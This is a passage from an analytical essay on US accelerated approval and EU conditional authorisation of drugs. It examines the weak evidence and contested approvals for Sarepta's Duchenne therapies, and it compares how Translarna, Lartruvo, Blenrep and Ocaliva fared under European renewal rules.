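Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, describes how hard it was to find out how much dystrophin Exondys 51 produced. Sarepta first tested the drug on 12 boys, four of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks. In 2013, researchers reported that the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin had risen to 23% of normal. But they had counted a fibre as positive if it contained any dystrophin, so a muscle in which every fibre had 1% of the normal amount would score 100%.

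FDA had three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which samples were taken first, and the gains shrank. After 180 weeks of treatment, Sarepta counted dystrophin in 17.4% of fibres, against 1.1% before treatment. On a second test, which measures the amount of the protein, the gain was 0.93% of the normal level. Even this gain was uncertain, because most of the pre-treatment samples came from other boys and all came from a different muscle.

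A cleaner comparison in 2016 used samples from the same muscle in the same boys before and after 48 weeks on the drug. Dystrophin rose by between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal level. FDA's reviewers had thought that a boy would need about 10% to benefit.

### The dispute inside FDA

Janet Woodcock, then head of FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve Exondys 51, but Ellis Unger, who headed the office that reviewed it, was opposed. In June 2016 Woodcock told Sarepta that FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days if the new samples showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. She found the results disappointing, and the four days passed without an approval, but on 14 July she concluded that the drug qualified anyway.

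Woodcock argued that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but think too little about rejecting one that works, which harms patients. She said nobody knew how much dystrophin was needed because no drug had ever raised it, and that a few boys might have responded well even if the average did not show it. She also said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", since without an approval it would run out of money to study this drug and others like it.

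Unger replied that she had no reliable data connecting such a small gain to any benefit, and that dystrophin levels in the trials didn't match how well the boys did. He worried that families would give up other treatments for false hope, and that boys with a fatal disease would get a dose too low to help them. He also feared an approval would suggest that political pressure and intimidation guided the FDA's decisions.

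Unger seems right about the evidence. If nobody knows how much dystrophin is enough, that is a reason to doubt that a tiny gain helps as well as to doubt the 10% figure, and the gap between them was more than thirtyfold. Woodcock's point about the two kinds of mistake is good, but it applies to every drug for a fatal disease and can't show that this one was reasonably likely to work. Her point about money may have been correct as a prediction, but it isn't part of the legal standard.

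Families were closely involved throughout. Woodcock had the reviewers join her at six to twelve meetings with patient groups, which boys with the disease and their parents often attended. One reviewer called the meetings "intense," "personal," and "intimidating". FDA also received many letters from the public and Congress, some of them abusive. *FDA Oks first muscular dystrophy drug; awaits proof it works* (Perrone, 2016) reported an intense public campaign by patients and doctors.

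In April 2016, after a long and emotional public session, FDA's advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval of Exondys 51. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives, and the other ten members opposed approval 7 to 3. A 2012 law required FDA to seek patients' views, and Woodcock advised the panel to use them when weighing benefits against risks. Families are the best judges of how much risk is worth taking and which abilities matter most to a boy, but they are much less able to judge whether the drug is working, because Duchenne progresses at very different speeds in different boys.

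Unger appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Borio, then FDA's acting chief scientist, found that Unger had had a fair chance to make his case to Woodcock. She pointed out that nobody else had formally reviewed the science, and her board urged Califf to review it himself or ask a panel of experts to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and FDA approved the drug on 19 September 2016.

### A trial that compares two doses

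The approval letter, in FDA's *Approval Package* (2016), required a two-year randomized trial, to be completed by November 2020 and reported by May 2021. The trial would use the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, in which an examiner scores a boy from 0 to 2 on each of 17 tasks, such as standing up and hopping, for a maximum of 34 points.

FDA required Sarepta to compare the approved weekly dose with a much higher one, such as the same dose every day, but didn't require a placebo group. Families would probably have refused a placebo once they could get the drug, and Sarepta had said even before approval that a placebo trial was no longer feasible. Unger blamed the expectations that the early publicity had raised.

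This design is unlikely to give a clear answer. If boys on the two doses do equally well, it could be because both doses work or because neither does. If boys on the high dose do better, the drug has an effect, but the dose patients have been taking since 2016 was too low.

The May 2021 deadline passed without Exondys 51 gaining full approval. Asianet Newsable's *SRPT Stock Climbs After Sarepta Seeks Permanent FDA Nod* reported in mid-2026 that Sarepta still hadn't applied for it. The drug's label continues to warn that its approval may depend on confirming a benefit. In its 2016 letter, the FDA warned that it might withdraw the drug if a trial failed or was neglected. FDORA has since made withdrawal easier, but Exondys 51 is still on sale.

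The letter also gave Sarepta a voucher, which it could use or sell, for faster FDA review of another drug. The only ground FDA listed for revoking the voucher was failure to market Exondys 51 within a year, so Sarepta could keep it whether or not the drug turned out to work.

### The failure of the sister drugs

In 2016 Sarepta also committed to a two-year controlled trial of drugs of the same type for exon 45 or 53. The trial, ESSENCE, tested two such drugs and took nine years. Before the results came in, FDA granted accelerated approval to both, Vyondys 53 (golodirsen) in 2019 and Amondys 45 (casimersen) in 2021.

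ESSENCE was a much better test than anything Sarepta had done for Exondys 51. It randomly assigned 225 boys aged 6 to 13 to a drug or a placebo, and neither the families nor the researchers knew which. Sarepta (2025) announced in November that after 96 weeks, boys on the drugs climbed four steps faster than boys on the placebo, by 0.05 steps per second. For a boy who climbs one step per second, that would cut a four-second climb to about 3.8 seconds. The P value was 0.309, so if the drugs did nothing, a gap at least this large would still appear in about three trials out of ten.

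The company blamed the pandemic for part of the failure. In March 2026 Sarepta (2026) reported a difference of 0.06 steps per second, which rose to 0.12 (P = 0.050) when the analysis left out 23 boys whose first stair test took place during the worst of the disruption.

The company chose this analysis after the main one had failed, although it is reasonable to worry about those first tests, and boys were excluded by date rather than by how they did. If the difference was 0.06 with the 23 boys and 0.12 without them, then by a rough calculation the placebo group did better by about half a step per second among those 23. The pandemic should have disrupted tests in both the drug and placebo groups, so it's hard to see why it would favour placebo so heavily. Chance is a more likely explanation in such a small group, and it could also account for the gain among the rest.

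Sarepta also relies on records of patients treated outside trials. It says that people on Vyondys 53 needed a ventilator at night 7.5 years later than others. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. A man who starts the drug at 20, before he needs a ventilator, already had a slower-progressing disease before he took it than a boy who needed a ventilator at 16. Unless the researchers correct for this, including patients like him will make the drug look more effective than it is.

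Rather than offer to give up the two indications, Sarepta asked FDA to convert them to ordinary approvals, citing the failed trial and the patient records. FDA agreed to consider the applications but left open whether the data were adequate. Sarepta announced in June 2026 that a decision was due by 28 February 2027. Both drugs remain on sale in the meantime.

Stock analysts took the FDA's acceptance of the filing as a good sign. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reports that the investment bank Jefferies also pointed to the departures of the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, and of Vinay Prasad, who had run the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. Jefferies thought their successors might be more lenient on rare diseases. If so, what happens to a drug after a failed trial depends partly on who runs the FDA.

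Sarepta has good reason to try, because its three exon-skipping drugs brought in about $240 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Sarepta, 2026).

### Elevidys and the EMBARK trial

Elevidys (delandistrogene moxeparvovec) is a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a gene into muscle cells. The full dystrophin gene is too big for the virus, so it carries a gene for a much shorter protein, micro-dystrophin. FDA accepted micro-dystrophin as a surrogate and required a study of boys' movement to confirm the benefit (Nakamura, Takashima and colleagues, 2026, *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products*). Nobody makes this protein naturally, so the experience of people with Becker muscular dystrophy is a weaker guide than it was for Exondys 51. Elevidys cost $3.2 million per patient at launch.

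Peter Marks, who then ran the centre for biological products, overruled his reviewers to approve Elevidys. The first approval, on 22 June 2023, covered only boys aged 4 and 5 who could walk. The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was already under way, as reformers had long wanted, and its results came four months later.

EMBARK enrolled 125 boys aged 4 to 7 who could walk and gave them Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, the boys on Elevidys had gained an average of 2.6 points on the 34-point North Star scale, and those on placebo had gained 1.9. Both groups improved because boys with Duchenne usually keep gaining skills until about age seven. The difference of 0.7 points was not statistically significant, so the trial failed on its main outcome.

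Some secondary outcomes were better with Elevidys. Boys on the drug took less time to get up from the floor and to walk ten metres than boys on placebo. Researchers normally treat such results with caution when the main outcome has failed, because a trial with many measures will often produce a few good results by chance. In Elevidys's favour, both tests measure abilities that matter to a child, and both showed a better result with the drug.

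On 20 June 2024 FDA converted Elevidys's approval to an ordinary one for patients aged 4 and over who could walk, and granted accelerated approval for those in the same age group who couldn't. Marks had again overruled staff who thought the evidence fell short. He reasoned that the secondary outcomes, taken with the rest of the data, were convincing enough.

Four months earlier, Marks had ordered the withdrawal of Pepaxto. The cases differed, since Pepaxto may have shortened lives and people with multiple myeloma had other drugs. But the conversion of Elevidys is hard to reconcile with the idea that a confirmatory trial decides whether a drug stays on the market. FDA could have left the accelerated approval in place and asked for another trial, as it did with Lumakras, without taking the drug from anyone.

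Extending the approval is harder to defend than converting it. EMBARK enrolled no boys over seven and none who had lost the ability to walk, so it couldn't show that Elevidys helped them. The dose also rises with body weight, so a teenager gets far more of the virus than a small boy, and the virus can injure the liver.

### Two deaths and a week without shipments

In March 2025 a teenager who couldn't walk died of liver failure after taking Elevidys, and another died in June. A third patient died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy in a trial for another muscle disease. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta had already stopped supplying patients who couldn't walk, but at first it refused to stop for the others. On 21 July it agreed to pause all shipments from the next day. On 28 July the FDA said shipments could resume for patients who could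 walk.

The 2024 conversion had weakened FDA's position. Elevidys still had accelerated approval for patients who couldn't walk, so FDA could have used the faster withdrawal procedure for that use. For patients who could walk, the drug had ordinary approval, and FDA would have needed to find an imminent hazard or go through the slow ordinary process. FDA instead made a public request, which Sarepta refused for a few days.

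In November 2025 FDA approved a new label for Elevidys with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about severe liver injury and liver failure. The label restricts the drug to patients aged 4 and over who can walk. FDA had approved it for patients who can't walk 17 months earlier, and removed that indication for safety reasons before a confirmatory trial had settled whether the drug helped them.

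Sarepta wants that indication back. It is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that dampens the immune system, protects the liver in about 25 patients who can't walk. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s new CEO confident in clinical execution as DMD competitors close in* reports that the company plans to show FDA the first 12 weeks of safety data in early 2027. Those data could show whether the treatment is safer but would provide little evidence of whether Elevidys works in these patients.

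About 1,500 people have received Elevidys since 2023. The infusion can't be undone, whereas a family that loses confidence in Exondys 51 can stop treatment. Families and doctors have become more cautious about Elevidys since the deaths, and its quarterly sales fell from $181 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $83.5 million two years later, even though sales in Japan began in March 2026.

### Why the drugs stayed

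The argument for keeping these drugs is that Duchenne is rare and progresses slowly. Each mutation affects only a small share of patients, so a large trial may be impossible. A drug that slightly slows muscle loss might show little benefit after two years but still let a man breathe unaided for several more years. Patients don't regain the muscle they lose while waiting for better evidence. The exon-skipping drugs also seem fairly safe, as side effects in the ESSENCE trial were mostly mild and about as common as with placebo.

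The patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy reported both the missed target and the favourable safety results in *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial* (2025). Its president, Pat Furlong, later thanked the FDA for its "regulatory adaptability" in accepting the applications for full approval. Such groups have a stronger claim to speak for patients than a company does, but a group that has campaigned for a drug will also find it hard to accept that the drug doesn't work.

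These arguments would justify keeping almost any drug for a rare, slowly progressing disease. If ESSENCE was too small and short to count against Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, and nobody can run a bigger trial, then no result could realistically end their approvals, and the requirement to confirm a benefit would be a formality. Approving such drugs permanently on weak evidence and paying less for them would be more honest than continuing to promise proof.

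Makena's patients also had no other approved drug, and groups defended it too, but its approval ended. Preterm birth is common enough for a trial as large as PROLONG, whose failure was difficult to explain away. Duchenne is fatal, and the parents of boys who have it follow the research for years, whereas women took Makena for a few months and most of them didn't lose a baby. The Duchenne families naturally organised better, and officials who met their sons repeatedly would have found it harder to take a drug away.

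FDA is stricter about Duchenne treatments that aren't yet on the market. In November 2026 it refused Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy, deramiocel, for the second time. BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* reports that the company claimed success in a placebo-controlled trial of 106 patients, while FDA's staff said the trial had missed its planned goals. FDA's advisers had voted 9 to 3 against the therapy for heart disease in Duchenne. Families' need was as great as in 2016, but Capricor had to convince FDA before it could sell anything, whereas Sarepta's drugs stay on sale until FDA acts against them.

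Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers and others about accelerated approvals. Those interviewed named a small effect on the surrogate endpoint and a badly designed confirmatory trial as signs that an approval would go poorly, and Exondys 51 had both from the start.

The lack of alternatives may not protect Exondys 51 from withdrawal for much longer. Dyne Therapeutics expects FDA to decide by 21 January 2027 on zeleciment rostudirsen, a rival drug for the same mutations, and Oppenheimer analysts expect the drug to be approved and take most of the market. Sarepta's chief executive, Michael Severino, doubts that stable patients will switch quickly. If FDA approves the rival, it could withdraw Exondys 51 without leaving patients untreated, though Dyne might still have to prove that its drug helps them.

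## The EU's one-year conditional authorization and its renewals

PTC Therapeutics sold another Duchenne drug, Translarna, in Europe for more than ten years under an authorization that had to be renewed every year. One confirmatory trial failed in 2015 and another in 2022. The European Commission refused to renew the authorization in March 2025, after its scientific advisers had recommended against renewal four times. The cancer drugs Lartruvo and Blenrep left the European market much faster after their trials failed.

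### The four conditions

Companies apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for EU-wide authorization. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use assesses the drug and gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. An ordinary authorization lasts five years and, after one renewal, usually has no end date.

A conditional marketing authorization (CMA) is open to drugs for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, drugs for rare diseases, and products for public health emergencies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), the committee must find that a drug without complete clinical data meets all four of these conditions:

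1. Its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
2. The company is likely to be able to supply the complete data.
3. It meets an unmet medical need, because no satisfactory treatment exists or because it offers a major advantage over existing ones.
4. The benefit to public health of having it immediately outweighs the risk of acting before the data are complete.

For cancer drugs, the evidence accepted in the EU looks much like the evidence accepted in the US, although the first condition sounds stricter than the American test. That test requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 of the 28 main studies behind the EU authorizations had a single arm, and that a typical study measured the drug's effect in about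 100 patients.

The second condition requires regulators to predict whether the company will be able to collect complete data. If a company can show that it never will, for example because the disease is too rare, it can seek authorization under exceptional circumstances instead. Regulators reassess drugs authorized this way every year but don't expect to convert them to standard authorization. Defenders of the American Duchenne drugs argue that a large enough trial may be impossible. Under the European rules, a company must at least choose between making that argument and promising a trial.

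The authorization lists the company's specific obligations and their due dates. EMA must publish both, and the package leaflet must tell patients that the authorization is conditional.

Companies had requested a CMA in their original application for only 14 of the first 30 drugs to receive one, according to the European Medicines Agency's ten-year review, *Conditional marketing authorisation*. For the rest, it came up during the assessment, often because the evidence fell short of what an ordinary authorization requires. The companies behind 18 of the 26 cancer drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied had asked for one from the start. Maksimova and colleagues worry that companies have learned how little evidence is enough, and that the standard may slip as each new drug is compared with the last.

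### How a renewal works

The Commission's 2006 regulation sets the first two steps of the annual renewal. The other steps come from *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004*, the main law on EU-wide authorizations.

1. At least six months before the year ends, the company applies to EMA and reports on the progress of its specific obligations.
2. The committee has 90 days to give an opinion. It considers whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, and whether to keep or change the obligations and their due dates.
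3. If the company disagrees, it has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days, counted from the same opinion, to give its reasons. The committee then has another 60 days to reach a final opinion.
4. The Commission drafts a decision and must explain any departure from the committee's opinion. Member states normally have 22 days to comment. If they raise important new scientific questions, the file goes back to EMA.
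5. The Commission takes the final decision.

These steps can outlast the authorization. If a company applies exactly six months before expiry and the committee recommends refusal on day 90, the company can give its reasons for contesting the recommendation as late as day 150, and the committee can take until day 210 to answer them. The authorization expires at about day 180, before the Commission has begun its part.

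A conditional authorization lapses automatically at the end of its one-year term only if the company doesn't apply for renewal in time. Otherwise it remains valid until the Commission decides, because, according to the regulation, medicines should leave the market only for reasons of public health. As in the United States, the drug stays on sale until officials act.

FDA can leave an overdue approval alone indefinitely, whereas EU regulators must review every conditional drug once a year. At each review, the company must also satisfy the committee again that the benefits outweigh the risks. But the committee can renew an authorization even when a study is late, and it can move the study's due date as part of the renewal.

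### Non-renewal, suspension and revocation

When the Commission refuses a renewal, the authorization ends without anyone having to show that the company broke a rule. The Commission can also revoke an authorization before the year is up, sometimes over the company's objection, as it did with the liver drug Ocaliva. Suspension stops sales, and the Commission can lift it if the problem is solved. Finally, the Commission can vary an authorization by narrowing the approved use. It did this with vandetanib after eleven years, and some patients were no longer covered.

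Since January 2019, the law has also covered companies that neglect their studies. If EMA concludes that the holder of a CMA has failed to meet its obligations, the Commission "shall adopt a decision to vary, suspend or revoke" the authorization. This is firmer than the American statute, under which FDA "may" withdraw an approval. EMA can avoid that conclusion, though, by agreeing to a later deadline. The Commission didn't need this power against Lartruvo, Blenrep or Translarna, because all three drugs had failed in trials.

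In an emergency, a single member state can suspend a drug's use on its territory, provided it informs the Commission and EMA by the next working day.

### Outcomes since 2006

By the end of 2023 the EU had granted 89 CMAs, almost half of them in the previous four years. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Monthly statistics report* (2026), the committee recommended eight more in 2024, eight in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. The total has therefore probably passed 100.

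Nobody seems to have published outcomes for all the EU's conditional authorizations, but three counts cover most of the period. The second, from *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs* by Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, excludes vaccines. I calculated its last figure by subtraction.

| Count | Drugs | Converted | Ended while conditional | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CMAs, to June 2016 (European Medicines Agency) | 30 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
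| All except vaccines, to November 2022 (Manellari and colleagues) | 71 | 33 | 3 | 35 |
| Cancer drugs authorized 2017–2022, to March 2025 (Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues) | 26 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

In the first ten years, no authorization ended because a drug didn't work. Two ended, both for pandemic flu vaccines that their makers withdrew for commercial reasons. No drug still conditional in June 2016 had held that status for more than five years, so the programme was too new for long delays to show up. By November 2022, three non-vaccine authorizations had ended while conditional, and only Lartruvo's ended for lack of efficacy.

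Manellari and colleagues note that 4% of CMAs had ended this way, compared with 16% of drugs authorized by the standard procedure since 2002. Many of the standard drugs had been on the market much longer, and companies drop old products for various commercial reasons, so the lower rate doesn't mean that conditional drugs are less risky.

EMA's ten-year review found that companies generally met their due dates. They delivered data more than a month early for 20 of 61 obligations, and regulators extended the deadline by more than a year for only 11 of 87. Some changes to obligations resulted from good news, such as patients living longer than expected, which delayed the final count of deaths. In the United States, about half the trials that had come due were late. EMA was reviewing its own programme, but a plausible reason for the better European record is that most of the studies were already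 under way when regulators imposed them.

### How long a one-year authorization lasts

Of the 26 cancer drugs in the study by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, published in October 2026, ten had converted to ordinary authorizations by 31 March 2025, two had ended and 14 were still conditional. The median time to conversion or withdrawal was 4.46 years, long enough to require four annual renewals. Eight of the 14 drugs still conditional had already passed their fourth anniversary.

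That median takes the pending drugs into account. The 12 drugs that had converted or ended took a median of only about 2.6 years. The longer figure is the better guide, but it depends heavily on one drug. Only five of the 26 drugs had been followed for at least 4.46 years, the age at which one of them, the ovarian cancer drug rucaparib, converted. If rucaparib had stayed conditional, the median would have been longer, or impossible to calculate.

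Rucaparib counts as converted because it kept its authorization for one use, even though regulators removed the use for which they had first authorized it. Its confirmatory trial, ARIEL4, had failed to show that patients lived longer than on chemotherapy. European statistics track whole drugs, while American ones track each indication, so a loss that FDA would record as a withdrawal can be missing from the European count.

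The dates in the study imply that the 26 drugs together passed about 70 anniversaries of their authorization. Regulators refused renewal at one of them, Blenrep's third. At most of those anniversaries there was little new to judge. The median drug's last obligation was due 3.95 years after authorization, and nine drugs had one due after more than five years, so regulators expected several renewals from the start. The annual renewal checks a drug's safety and the progress of its trials, but the evidence on whether the drug works arrives much later.

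Four of the 14 conditional drugs had passed their latest due date.

| Drug | Latest due date | Time overdue at 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan (breast cancer) | March 2022 | 3 years |
| Sotorasib (lung cancer) | March 2023 | 2 years |
| Lorlatinib (lung cancer) | June 2024 | 9 months |
| Selpercatinib (lung and thyroid cancer) | February 2025 | 1 month |

This shows that a conditional authorization can continue past its deadline, but not that the companies failed to deliver the data. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues don't give the dates on which data arrived, and EMA may have been reviewing them or may have agreed to an extension. Six of the ten drugs that converted did so 7 to 15 months after their due date. By that standard, lorlatinib and selpercatinib were not unusually late.

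The other two, trastuzumab deruxtecan and sotorasib, were. Trastuzumab deruxtecan probably isn't a failing drug, since European cancer guidelines give it their highest grade of recommendation for the use in question. Sotorasib, sold in the United States as Lumakras, is more worrying because the FDA also declined to convert its accelerated approval to full approval.

Patients use these drugs and health systems pay for them while their status is unsettled. Spain had agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 drugs by December 2025. The median time from authorization to public funding was 2.38 years, so Spain began paying for a typical drug about two years before regulators settled its status.

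### Lartruvo: removed within months

Doctors gave Lartruvo (olaratumab) with the older drug doxorubicin to treat advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. The EU granted it a conditional marketing authorization in 2016 based on a single early trial in which patients on the combination lived longer than those on doxorubicin alone. Its maker, Eli Lilly, had to submit the results of a larger trial, ANNOUNCE, by January 2020.

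Lilly gave EMA the first results in January 2019, a year early. Among 509 patients, adding Lartruvo to doxorubicin had not extended survival. EMA advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug, and the Commission revoked the authorization that July.

ANNOUNCE had tested the same combination in the same disease, so Lilly couldn't argue, as Genentech had with Avastin, that the trial had studied a different treatment. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting Lartruvo during the trial. Patients lost little when the drug was withdrawn because they could still get doxorubicin. But Vallano, Pontes and Agustí (2023), in *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*, report that thousands of people in the EU had already taken Lartruvo, at a cost of more than €30 million.

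### Blenrep: refused, then authorized again

Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin), made by GSK, received its CMA in August 2020 for people whose multiple myeloma had worsened after four earlier treatments. The main trial compared two doses of the drug and did not include a group on another treatment. About a third of patients responded to each dose.

In November 2022 GSK announced that a confirmatory trial had failed to show that Blenrep alone delayed the disease significantly longer than an existing two-drug treatment. FDA asked GSK to withdraw the American approval, and the company agreed that same month. In Europe, the committee recommended refusing the next annual renewal in September 2023. GSK asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its opinion in December. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues date the end of the authorization to 14 December 2023, about 13 months after the trial result.

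The American approval had no end date, yet the company gave it up faster. Annual renewal guarantees that regulators will eventually consider a failed trial, but withdrawal can be faster when the regulator asks for it immediately and the company agrees.

GSK went on testing Blenrep in combination with other myeloma drugs. Two trials showed that these combinations kept the disease from progressing for longer than standard ones, and in July 2025 the Commission authorized Blenrep again, for patients who had had at least one earlier treatment. The 2023 refusal concerned Blenrep on its own in much sicker patients, so the new authorization doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. Losing the authorization didn't stop GSK from finding better evidence, which weakens the argument made by Genentech and Makena's owner that a drug should stay on sale while its maker looks for it.

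### Translarna: ten years of renewals

In some boys with Duchenne, a mutation puts a stop signal in the middle of the dystrophin gene. Translarna (ataluren) is meant to make the cell read past it and produce the whole protein. Its early placebo-controlled trial measured how far boys could walk in six minutes, and it missed its main goal. The committee initially recommended refusing the drug, then changed its mind after a re-examination. Vallano and colleagues attributed the authorization to the drug's reasonable safety and to contextual reasons, in the absence of conclusive evidence that it worked.

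| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Committee recommends refusing authorization |
| May 2014 | Committee reverses its opinion |
| July 2014 | Commission grants the CMA |
| October 2015 | First confirmatory trial misses its main goal |
| June 2022 | Second confirmatory trial misses its main goal |
| September 2023 | Committee recommends against renewal |
| January 2024 | Committee confirms this after a re-examination |
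| May 2024 | Commission sends the opinion back |
| June 2024 | Committee recommends against renewal again |
| October 2024 | Committee confirms this after a second re-examination |
| March 2025 | Commission refuses renewal |

After the 2015 failure, regulators kept renewing the authorization, and in 2018 they extended it to younger children, aged two to five. They also required another trial, which took until 2022 to report. Most of the delay comes from the decision to keep renewing the authorization and require that trial. The FDA similarly accepted replacement trials for Tecentriq and Lumakras.

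PTC's 2022 trial failed in the group of boys chosen for the main analysis, but among all the boys enrolled, those on the drug lost walking ability a little more slowly. The company also pointed to a registry in which treated boys kept walking for years longer than untreated boys in other records, a comparison with the same weakness as Sarepta's. The Commission nevertheless asked the committee to weigh all this evidence again, and the committee reached the same conclusion.

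Translarna stayed on sale for 18 months after the first recommendation against renewal, because its authorization remained valid during the dispute. Treatment cost more than €200,000 a year per patient. Vallano and colleagues, writing before the committee first voted against renewal, cited Translarna in arguing that CMAs should be reversible but in practice "barely are".

After the refusal, the Commission told member states that they could use other provisions of EU law to keep supplying the drug, so not every patient lost access. Maksimova and colleagues had suggested a similar approach, a gradual phase-out for patients who seem to benefit individually. They also warned that such benefits are easy to overestimate, which is particularly true in Duchenne because it progresses so unevenly.

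### One trial for both decisions

In Europe, as in the United States, it is harder to recruit for a trial once the drug is on sale. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* (2026), by Liu, Thomas and colleagues, one of whom works at EMA, discusses getting around this by basing both the conditional and the ordinary authorization on a single randomized trial. Regulators would look at an early measure partway through and at survival at the end.

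One example is a cancer trial of 478 patients. At about 15 months, the company compares how many patients in each group have no detectable cancer. If the new drug does clearly better on this measure and survival looks no worse, the company can apply for a conditional marketing authorization (CMA). By then 88% of the patients have enrolled, so selling the drug can do little harm to recruitment. The final survival result comes at about 28 months, after 245 deaths.

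Some companies had proposed counting the trial as a success if either measure is positive. Liu and colleagues object that a drug could then pass because of remissions without helping anyone live longer. They want to require that both be positive.

Looking so early means that many good drugs would have to wait for the final result, because even if a drug works as well as hoped, the trial has only a 57% chance of showing this at 15 months. Patients in the comparison group may also leave the trial once the drug is on sale. But in this example the wait after a CMA would be little more than a year, compared with the four years or so that cancer drugs have typically needed.

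### The EU reform

In April 2023 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's main pharmaceutical laws. The proposal keeps the conditional marketing authorization, but companies would renew it every year for the first three years and every two years after that. A drug that stayed conditional for four and a half years would need three renewals instead of four, and a drug like Translarna would need six instead of nine in its first ten years. Companies could also get conditional authorization for a new use of a drug that already has an ordinary authorization, much as FDA grants accelerated approval for individual indications.

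Less frequent reviews would save work, but at the wrong time. Renewals would stay annual in the early years, when there is usually little new evidence, and become less frequent after year three, just as the results of many confirmatory trials come due. Regulators could still revoke an authorization between renewals, but they would have to start the case themselves. Setting each renewal for a few months after the trial's due date would make more sense.

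Maksimova and colleagues also report a concern among Swedish government bodies that wider use of early authorization will lower the standard of evidence. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the reform in December 2025. The 2006 regulation, with its annual renewals, was still in force in May 2026, and the new schedule will take effect only if the final law includes it.

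## Ocaliva: one drug under American and European rules

Ocaliva (obeticholic acid), a drug for a rare liver disease, allows a nearly controlled comparison of the American and European systems. In 2016 FDA granted it accelerated approval and the European Commission granted it a conditional authorization. Both decisions relied on the same surrogate endpoint, pending the same confirmatory trial, which failed. In Europe the authorization ended in November 2024, after a company won a twelve-week delay in court. In the United States the drug stayed on sale until its maker agreed in September 2025 to withdraw it.

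The comparison is imperfect, partly because the regulators dealt with different companies. Intercept Pharmaceuticals sold Ocaliva in the United States, while Advanz Pharma held the European authorization.

### A blood enzyme as the surrogate

In primary biliary cholangitis, the immune system slowly destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. Bile builds up and scars the liver, which may eventually fail. Most patients are women. The standard treatment is an older drug, ursodeoxycholic acid, but about 40% of patients can't tolerate it or don't respond well enough, according to *COBALT* (Kowdley, Hirschfield and colleagues, 2024), a report on the Intercept-funded confirmatory trial. Ocaliva was meant for these patients.

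The disease moves slowly, so a trial that counts deaths and transplants takes many years. Regulators instead accepted a fall in alkaline phosphatase (ALP), an enzyme whose level in the blood rises when bile ducts are damaged. In Ocaliva's first large trial, about 46% of patients on the drug reached a preset ALP level with normal bilirubin, another marker of liver damage, within a year, compared with 10% on placebo.

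EMA's *Vedecké závery* (the Slovak text of its committee's scientific conclusions) acknowledges that in 2016 it was uncertain how closely these blood tests matched patients' outcomes. The COBALT trial was supposed to settle that.

### A trial that patients could leave

COBALT began in February 2015, more than a year before either approval. Patients took Ocaliva or a placebo, and the researchers measured the time until each patient died, needed a transplant or developed a serious complication of liver failure. They expected 40% of placebo patients to reach one of these outcomes within eight years and designed the trial to detect a fall to about 26%. This required 428 patients and 127 outcomes. Recruitment was difficult, so they loosened the entry criteria and eventually used 137 sites in 27 countries.

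Starting early didn't protect COBALT, because after the approvals, patients who suspected they were on placebo could leave and ask their own doctors for the drug. Many could probably guess which they were taking, since an ordinary blood test would show whether their ALP had fallen. The trial stopped in December 2021. *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists*, a review of this class of drugs, explains that a long placebo-controlled trial was no longer feasible with treatments on sale.

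The final analysis covered 334 patients. A bad outcome occurred in 48 of the 168 patients on Ocaliva (28.6%) and 48 of the 166 on placebo (28.9%). The hazard ratio, which compares how fast bad outcomes accumulate in the two groups, was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. Its plausible range was 0.68 to 1.51, so the drug could have cut the risk by about a third or raised it by about half. The range excludes the 40% reduction the researchers had planned to detect.

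Kowdley and colleagues blame the lack of difference between the groups on switching, which was more common in the placebo group. Switching hides part of a real benefit, but it has to be very common to hide all of it. Suppose Ocaliva cuts bad outcomes from 30 in 100 patients to 18, and a third of the placebo patients switch to it on the first day. The placebo group would still have about 26 bad outcomes per 100 patients, well above 18. In a trial this small, switching and chance together could hide a modest benefit, but they are a poor explanation for identical results if the drug works well.

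The researchers also tried to correct for switching by no longer counting patients once they switched and giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed. This moved the result in Ocaliva's favour. However, the method works only if the researchers know why patients left, and a patient who feels worse may leave for reasons that blood tests don't detect.

EMA's committee checked whether Ocaliva helped patients with early disease, and EMA's *Ocaliva*, its account of the case, reports that they did no better on the drug than on placebo. This counts against a stronger objection to COBALT, that it enrolled the wrong patients. In May 2021 FDA told doctors not to give Ocaliva to people with the most advanced cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), and about 55% of COBALT's patients fell into the group covered by that warning, so the drug might have helped people at an earlier stage and harmed the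 rest.

### Comparisons with patients outside the trial

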